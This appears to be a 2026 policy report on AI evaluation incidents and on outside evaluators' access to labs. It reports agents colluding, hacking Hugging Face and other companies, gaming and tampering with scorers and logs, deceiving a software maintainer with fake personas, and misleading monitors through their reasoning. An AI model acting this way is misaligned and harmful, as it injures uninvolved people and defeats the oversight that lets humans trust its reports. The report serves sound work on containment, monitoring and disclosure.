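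METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already calculate the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

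According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 19 July, agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

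The break-in happened during a test, but OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. When it reviewed old training runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. If a lab secures only its tests, its models can still learn this behaviour in training. In January 2025, METR had criticised requiring tests only before public release. Such a rule wouldn't have covered the model behind most of the attack, which was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

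METR's investigation did not cover the events in training, OpenAI's safeguards, or its planned repairs, so the only evidence on those comes from OpenAI. The investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, had six days on OpenAI's premises. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI has since locked away the weights of the prototype's model family and removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or reinforcement learning. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

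### AISI: a test with the internet left on deliberately

The July incident at AISI also arose in a test, but no agent broke out of a sandbox. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. They ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

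In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several personas to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

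AISI partly blames its own design for this. Errors in some prompts made the challenge seem unsolvable within the rules, and no prompt told the agent to leave outsiders alone. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough. But the agent misbehaved even in some runs where it had everything it needed.

A clearer prompt might not have been enough. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. A model that reasons this way could also conclude that an instruction to leave real people alone did not apply.

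AISI now requires a specific reason to give a test internet access. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It has also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Gemini and Claude: tests with the internet left on by mistake

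Google's models entered real companies' systems during tests run by the outside evaluator Irregular. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that in May, Gemini was in a hacking exercise against a fictional company with the same name as a real one. Irregular had meant to keep the exercise offline, but Gemini could reach the internet. It entered three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it had found in a public repository. It stopped after identifying the companies as real, and Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly retrieved no information. Google confirmed the intrusions in September, after a newspaper had reported them.

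Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems on its side.

Anthropic has published the most detailed analysis of such cases, covering four incidents in seven runs. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, and it kept reasoning that everything it saw was simulated.

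In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and blamed the test set-up, but it changed its mind after replaying the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. In the replay, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the comparison may not predict how they would treat real systems.

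In another of the four cases, an internal research model also stopped when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually carried on attacking. A single run in which a model stops, as Gemini did, is therefore weak evidence that it will stop next time.

Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and the same is presumably true of AISI's and Google's. The Hugging Face case was the only one in which agents broke through a barrier that was supposed to hold. Evaluators could therefore have prevented most of the 2026 incidents by keeping the test environments offline. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent a repeat as agents improve, and they may well be right about future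 models.

None of these incidents arose in the labs' everyday internal use of models, perhaps partly because the labs had watched that use more closely. OpenAI monitored the models' reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations, especially external ones, in its security drive.

### How much network access a test needs

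Cutting off internet access protects outsiders more than any other measure, but it can lower the model's score. Human attackers look things up and download tools, and a model that can't do so may fail a task it could manage in real life. Anthropic accepts this drawback by default. It asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and to verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that strays outside the test's limits.

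Evaluators can also load tools in advance or provide a stored copy of selected web pages, but they then have to guess what the model will need, and a wrong guess can produce a false negative. They can estimate how much the lack of live internet access lowers performance by giving a weaker model the same tasks with and without it, although a stronger model might make better use of the internet.

A partly closed network can fail at any service that is still open. OpenAI provided its package service so that agents wouldn't need to contact public sites directly. But the agents all shared the service, and they used it to communicate with each other as well as to get out of the network.

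This also damaged the measurement, because when agents trade discoveries, their results are no longer independent and the score reflects what a group can do. METR also points out that the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, which would have made the model look better at hacking than it was. So even an evaluator who cares only about accurate scores has good reason to isolate agents from the internet and each other.

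Evaluators also need to separate successive runs. At AISI, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left on a public site. The agents that took over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July ran on a different model from the one behind the Hugging Face attack, but they relied on material left over from the earlier activity. Each run should start in a clean environment with new credentials.

### Realistic targets and impossible tasks

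Simulated targets protect outsiders only if the model can't reach real systems or can tell them from simulated ones. Evaluators can at least check that no real company shares the fictional company's name. Anthropic also advises phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If the model finds that such a claim is false, it has reason to doubt that anything else it sees is real.

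Realistic targets can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that Chris Canal's evaluation company, EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company told him that its model could look for flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheap and realistic, but it would mean testing the model on other people's systems without their consent. ExploitGym runs the vulnerable software on machines set up for the test, which keeps much of the realism but has no human defenders, as a real network would.

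Impossible tasks can themselves be dangerous. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard, and a new dangerous ability would show up there first, so dropping them all could hide it. Where possible, an evaluator should confirm that a solution exists. Otherwise, the agent needs a legitimate way to give up and report the problem, which OpenAI is now training its models to do.

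Limiting how long an agent can work also lowers the risk. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. But a tight limit would hide any ability that appears only after long work, and an attacker who stole the model could run it without that limit.

### Safeguards that can stay on

An evaluator measuring how well a model can hack has to switch off the filters that block hacking, but can leave other safeguards on. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and supporting software that its customers get. The model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

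These safeguards are meant to limit where a model acts, not its skill. They may still lower its score, because a cautious model could skip an attack that the rules allow. An evaluator can check for this by running some tasks with and without them in a fully isolated sandbox.

Instructions work much better on some models than on others. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often, but Mythos 5 hardly responded to signs that its targets were real. A prompt can reduce the number of attempts, but the evaluator still needs a closed network to contain the rest.

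### Who stops a run, and how fast

Labs and evaluators were slow to notice most of these incidents.

| Incident | Intrusion or attack began | Lab or evaluator learned of it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, followed by contact with Hugging Face |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual outgoing data |
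| Gemini at Irregular | May | By late July | A review by Irregular |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | A search for transcripts to give METR |

The agents at Hugging Face went from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. A person who reviews transcripts the next morning would be too late to stop them. People are better at judging context, but they make mistakes, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June.

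Anthropic has built a classifier that checks each of a model's actions before it runs. If the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and the next incident may look different.

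Automatic stops can also spoil a test. If a monitor wrongly stops one in 1,000 harmless actions, and its errors are independent, a run of 1,000 harmless actions has a 37 percent chance of finishing. For 95 percent of such runs to finish, the monitor must wrongly stop no more than about one action in 20,000. An evaluator can limit the damage by pausing a flagged run for human review instead of ending it, and by not counting stopped runs as failures of the model.

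A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors that rely on it. When Anthropic tried its after-the-fact monitors on the old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. A monitor should therefore compare the model's actions with the permitted scope and give little weight to the model's justifications. Outsiders can help find such weaknesses, and METR staff have tested one lab's internal monitoring.

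### Keeping test logs out of the model's reach

Evaluators use logs to score a test, detect misconduct and work out afterwards what happened. A model that can alter its own log can undermine all three uses. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do this so that the scorer would accept their cheating, and they found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found planted outputs of this kind in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, though all were small and easy to spot.

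Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same investigation, reports that the agents also changed some action logs they could reach, but that the transcripts didn't come from those logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts to change logs it saw affected the ones its graders and monitors use. That can be true even though METR found planted outputs, because when an agent controls a machine, an intact log will still record any false output the machine produces.

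A lab therefore has to store the log somewhere the agent can't write to, under credentials that the sandbox doesn't hold. It also needs a second record from equipment outside the sandbox, such as the network gateway, to compare with the first. Cryptographic fingerprints can reveal later changes to an entry, but they can't show that the entry was true when the system wrote it.

According to Greenblatt, the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents it studied. But a false entry planted to fool an automatic scorer would also mislead a human investigator. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts, eventually about 481 million of them, and that search was only as reliable as the logs.

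## What evaluators and staff may disclose

An evaluator with complete logs must still agree with the lab on how much of them others may see. Labs usually keep some control over this, and outsiders can't easily check their reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A lab is less likely to admit that it wants to hide a finding to avoid embarrassment.

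### Hazards, trade secrets and embarrassment

Almost everyone benefits when a lab keeps a working attack secret. Hiding a training method mainly protects the lab's own lead, while hiding a failure keeps customers, governments and other labs from learning something they could use.

One fact can fall under several of these headings, and its headings can change over time. While a filter has a gap, describing the gap would help attackers. Once the lab has closed it, the main remaining reason to keep it secret is embarrassment. Labs sometimes disclose such gaps anyway. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap in a 186-page risk report, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* highlighted it.

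An outsider can judge a lab's secrecy partly by what the lab withholds. Attackers and rivals mostly need methods, so a lab can usually remove those and still publish its conclusion. A missing conclusion therefore deserves more suspicion than missing methods, although confirming that something can be done sometimes helps a rival, and METR recognises this in its rules for its own staff. An outsider can also ask how long the secrecy will last. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once people have installed the fix, and a trade secret loses value as rivals catch up, so a lab that withholds information for either reason should often be able to name a date for publishing it.

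An evaluator who has seen the full draft can also count what the lab removes. Suppose a draft contains 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable passages based on non-public information, and the lab removes five of the favourable ones and 15 of the unfavourable ones. If the lab had chosen its 20 removals without regard to how they made it look, a split at least this lopsided against the unfavourable passages would happen only about once in 500 times. This wouldn't prove that the lab was hiding its failures, because the worst findings in a dangerous-capability evaluation are often the most useful to an attacker, so someone would still have to read the passages to judge why they were removed.

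### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

The best public case for studying these reasons is METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no payment. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR describes "unprecedented access" to internal data, including measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

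METR could publish its main estimates, which were that the pace had about doubled and that roughly 80 percent of the increase was due to AI. But METR reports that Anthropic exercised its right to redact most of the evidence behind them, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the same grounds. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged they made METR's work harder to check.

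METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it was hard to describe without revealing it.

Readers lost less information about the overall pace, since they can still see the benchmark composite, whose factor of 1.9 is close to METR's overall judgement. Anthropic made a real concession by letting METR include scores from unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the change to a single jump with Mythos. Readers can also see evidence for a slower pace, because METR got a factor of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The lower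 factor may be because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or because its earlier figures were too low.

The public evidence on AI's share of the speed-up is much thinner. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Readers can't combine these into an estimate of 80 percent or check whether progress is about to hit a bottleneck. A security team planning a slow upgrade would particularly want to know about bottlenecks, because it has to start work based on a forecast.

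Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

Anthropic's competitive reason is believable for most of the material it redacted. Rivals would want to know which methods had helped and what was still holding progress back. If faster progress is dangerous, the public also has an interest in keeping this information from them. But Anthropic's commercial interest would have led to the same redactions, so we can't tell from them which motive mattered more. Anthropic did let METR publish a conclusion that Anthropic had reason to dislike, which counts in its favour.

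The wording of Anthropic's August report is harder to defend on competitive grounds. Anthropic admitted only in the private version that the speed-up could plausibly exceed a factor of two, and that admission gives rivals no method to copy. Anthropic could later have redacted the private wording from METR's review but didn't, so by November at least it can't have considered the admission very sensitive. The missing qualification concerned the same factor that Anthropic's threshold uses, though companies cut qualifications from public documents for many reasons. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

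A lab can also stop an evaluator from answering a question at all, which leaves no finding to redact. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was able to report the change, but Bot Mutiny gives no reason for it.

### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

The November terms were better than those of some earlier agreements, which required METR to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. This veto affects even published reports, because the evaluator writes them knowing that the company can block them.

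For its pilot report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February and March 2026, METR removed the companies' veto but left them other protections. In November, Apollo Research agreed terms with OpenAI for two reports, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

| Arrangement | Could the developer stop the report? | What could it remove? | What could the evaluator say about removals? |
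|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier METR agreements | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | Only what the developer approved |
| METR's pilot with four developers | No, but it could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Any non-public information | That they had occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
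| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

The pilot's weakest term allowed a company to leave at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the departure. Suppose 20 percent of developers have a serious problem, and half of those leave quietly while everyone else stays. Only 11 percent of the developers in the published report would then have the problem, and readers would think the industry was safer than it is.

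Announcing exits would give a company with a fairly good result a reason to publish it, because readers who know that an evaluation took place may take silence as a sign of a bad result. Once that company publishes, the company with the next-best result has the same reason, and so on until only the worst results stay hidden. This pressure disappears if nobody knows which companies took part. It is also weaker when a company can plausibly claim that publication would help an attacker.

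METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The report also omits some interesting supporting details without marking the omissions. A commenter on the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

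METR has published criticism that a company would rather have avoided. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk in any case. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It published both the original review and a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, with an appendix on the differences, and told readers to use the original. This let Anthropic correct its report while the original criticism stayed public.

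A delay in publication can matter as much as a redaction, especially to someone deciding how to protect the next model. OpenAI says its agreements with embedded assessors let it ask them to postpone publication. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 came out 47 days after the date they described. If the best models' ability doubles every four months, the best model will be about 30 percent more capable after 47 days.

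### What staff tell an evaluator

Documents rarely explain why a lab made a decision, so evaluators also talk to the people who made it. Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There are good reasons for such a rule. An employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and an evaluator may misunderstand a casual remark. A formal statement also makes the company responsible for its accuracy, which is useful if the statement turns out to be false.

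The rule works badly when employees disagree with management. To request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only four people knew about it, OpenAI can probably guess who talked. An employee who foresees this may say nothing. Apollo can avoid the problem by finding the same fact in a log or training record, but whether it can do so depends a good deal on how much of OpenAI's data it can search.

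Apollo's terms would also have required METR to get Anthropic's confirmation before publishing the researchers' remarks about skipped experiments and hiring in its report on the company. Those remarks are opinions and can't be checked against logs, so it's hard to see what Anthropic would be confirming, other than that somebody held them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company described the matter as a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI didn't say what information was involved.

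The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He says he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and was given no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers' letter says sensitive details were removed before any materials were shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

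Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and denied being the source of a leak to the press. They feared that former colleagues were now afraid to speak because nobody could tell which conduct had been unacceptable. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

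Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a written policy while doing what everyone on the team does, and a company can enforce a real policy selectively. Outsiders would need to know what each researcher shared, who received it, what the policy allowed and whether OpenAI had punished others for the same thing. None of this is public. The three cases may also differ. Passing evidence to an evaluator the company has invited in is very different from passing material to people who work for its competitors, and there is little public information about what Wang allegedly did.

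Evaluators may lose information whichever account is right. If staff don't know what they may tell an outside evaluator, the cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator can't distinguish a cautious employee from one with nothing to report. So far the evidence for this effect is the researchers' own fear, and nobody has measured it. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its rules for talking to evaluators, without discussing anyone's dismissal.

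### Why evaluators keep their tasks secret

Evaluators also withhold information, especially their test tasks. If the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. A model with internet access can also look up a published solution during the test.

A simple case shows how much this can distort a score. Let *p* be the share of tasks the model could solve honestly and *c* the share that has leaked, and suppose it solves every leaked task. Its score is then

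*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

If the model could solve 30 percent of the tasks without having seen the answers, and 20 percent of the tasks have leaked, it will score 44 percent. A lab might then pay for a security upgrade that it doesn't yet need. The leak also spoils comparisons over time, because the evaluator can't tell how much of a new model's improvement is real.

An evaluator can look for leaks by keeping some tasks private and comparing the model's results on private and published tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose the model solves 50 percent of the published tasks and 30 percent of the private ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 250 times with 100 tasks in each group, but about once in five times with 20 in each. The method is therefore of little use for the longest tasks, because even METR's test suite had only five of them.

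When evaluators keep tasks secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Another group might have found the seven faulty tasks in METR's suite sooner if it had been able to read them. Evaluators can publish a few examples, and release old tasks once they are too easy for current models. This helps readers judge a test's general quality, but not whether the particular tasks behind a new result were sound.

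Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish enough evidence for outsiders to reach their own scientific conclusions. Outsiders may still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but as far as possible they shouldn't have to trust its scientific judgement. Publishing the evidence would let other scientists contribute and make it easier to tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that no evaluator can fully meet this standard. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code.

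She also argues that companies need to see one another's safety evidence in enough detail to repeat the work, and that they mostly learn about this evidence from publications. This is a good reason to publish evidence about monitoring or misconduct, where everyone gains if rivals copy what works, but a poor reason to publish how a lab sped up its research. Anthropic says it wants to avoid helping rivals do the same. The other two benefits would still apply to evidence of acceleration, so it needs some kind of check other than publication.

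### What biology and hacking results leave out

In biology, the details a reader needs to check a result can also help someone make a weapon. For its exercise with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported the number of participants, the time limit and the scores. Outsiders can't tell from those figures alone whether the graders were right to give no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If the graders were too strict, the model may be more dangerous than Anthropic concluded.

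The numbers are also small. On the bacteriophage task, 13 of 16 participants (81 percent) said they had needed the model. If those 16 were a random sample of similar experts, the true share could plausibly be between 54 and 96 percent. A second trial would narrow this range, but only someone with suitable experts, the unreleased materials and permission to use the model could run a close copy. Others can design a different test of the same ability, but if their results differ from the original, they won't know whether the tasks or the graders were responsible.

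Secrecy about hacking can often be temporary. When a test uncovers a software flaw, the evaluator can report it privately to the software's maintainers and publish once users have had time to install a fix. It is harder to predict when a way of getting past a model's safeguards will be safe to publish, because it may also work on other companies' models, and someone who has stolen an old copy of the weights never has to install the fix. There is no fix for knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a promise to publish it later would make little sense.

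A lab can still publish its conclusions promptly in both security and dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI did so when it warned about Astra, and readers could understand the warning without seeing a working attack.

### Making secrecy easier to check

Redaction statements take little effort and already help. METR's statements alone show that redactions removed nothing important to the pilot's conclusions beyond what METR identifies, but removed a great deal from the November assessment. The statements would be more useful if they also showed whether the withheld evidence raised or lowered the evaluator's estimate. An evaluator could publish the estimate it would have made from the public evidence alone next to the one it made from everything it saw. If the two were 1.5 and 2, readers would know how far they had to rely on the evaluator's word. The difference would rarely reveal a method,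 though a lab might object that it still gives something away.

Labs could also set expiry dates for commercial redactions. If better algorithms still halve the computing a model needs about every eight months, a technique that halves a lab's computing is equivalent to roughly eight months of the field's progress. The lab would need a further reason to hide it for five years. This estimate is crude, and some insights stay valuable for longer, but a default limit of a year or two would require labs to explain any longer redactions.

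Another remedy is to have someone outside the lab read the full version and judge the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did something like this. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and the review covered the redactions made for the public version. For a later review, METR had a confidential supplement with results from Anthropic's internal monitoring, and an earlier report with five passages that the public never saw. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. An outside reader therefore guards against abuse of redaction only if the reader's role includes judging the cuts.

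Governments could receive the private versions. Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report. Officials don't compete with the lab, and they can act on what they read. But a committee can leak, and a government may use the information in ways the lab didn't expect. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to cut off every customer arose partly from a dispute over a jailbreak. After that, a lab might well hesitate to disclose another weakness voluntarily. A legal duty to report would give it less choice. The public would still see only the verdict, but it would come from two readers who could contradict each other.

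None of these helps an employee who thinks that a redaction or a refused attestation is hiding a danger. Such an employee needs a channel to someone who is allowed to see the evidence, written rules on what they can hand over, and protection against dismissal for following those rules. The three OpenAI researchers wrote to the company's own oversight bodies, but only after they had lost their jobs. Clear rules might not have saved those jobs, since OpenAI says its policies were already clear, but an outsider could at least have compared the conduct with the rules. The recipient would also need strong security, because it would hold the secrets that several labs most want to protect, and attackers would soon target it.

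## Which institutions should hold the access

A body that holds several labs' secrets has to be hard to hack. It also needs people who can test a frontier model and will publish unwelcome results. The candidates to hold the access are a lab's own testing team, nonprofit evaluators who work inside the lab, commercial auditors and government institutes.

Until 2026, outside testers mostly got access to models shortly before they went on sale. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and that outside assessors had received early checkpoints and launch candidates of its o3 model.

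Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become such an evaluator, but the facts support its argument. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes during training in May, and only people inside the company could have seen the alert of 27 June.

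### METR's six people at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, a place to work in its offices, and roughly the same internal tools as its risk-assessment team. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

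Anthropic withholds a few defined categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It reasons that architecture could leak because METR also works with other labs, and that it seldom matters to a risk assessment. When it does matter, Anthropic can share architectural details after explicit internal approval. This limit is sensible because a person can remember an architecture and take that knowledge elsewhere. The exception could become important if labs adopt designs that no longer reason in readable language, since an evaluator would then need to know how the model works to judge whether anyone can monitor it.

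The six also work separately from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This separation limits leaks but leaves fewer colleagues to catch the team's mistakes.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. For the lowest, it decides what information a narrow study needs. The middle tier gets more, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic would eventually like several evaluators in the top tier, but each new team adds people whom an attacker could compromise. At the invented rate used earlier, 0.05 percent per person per year, the chance of at least one compromise among three teams of six would be about 0.9 percent a year. If every compromise led to a theft, that would exceed the half-point limit in the earlier example. A second and third team would probably also make fewer new discoveries than the first. Anthropic might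 do better to give one or two teams very deep access and the others less.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

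| Assessor | What it examines | Access and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
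| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site from early December; a handful of models, including at least one internal one |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to help monitor and debug training | Its own researchers and software inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that its team will check whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. METR has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

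Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail on working conditions. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. It provides devices, workspace and computing but pays no fee. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

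Evaluators who work on the lab's own devices avoid a weakness that hurt METR in March, when a researcher put a METR key on a personal server. The lab can log activity on its devices and cut off a lost one, but it can also see the evaluators' test questions and work out which employees the evaluators have been talking to.

The four agreements concern alignment and safeguards. None covers dangerous-capability evaluation, so OpenAI's own staff and outsiders with more ordinary access still have to measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon. Goodfire isn't really an outside check, because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help.

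### What Altman promised and what OpenAI gave

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the access was very narrow, only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots."

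Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. After the dismissals in October, employees on the approved list at least know that they may speak. Employees who are not on it cannot talk privately with the evaluators, and someone with an unwelcome concern may be among them.

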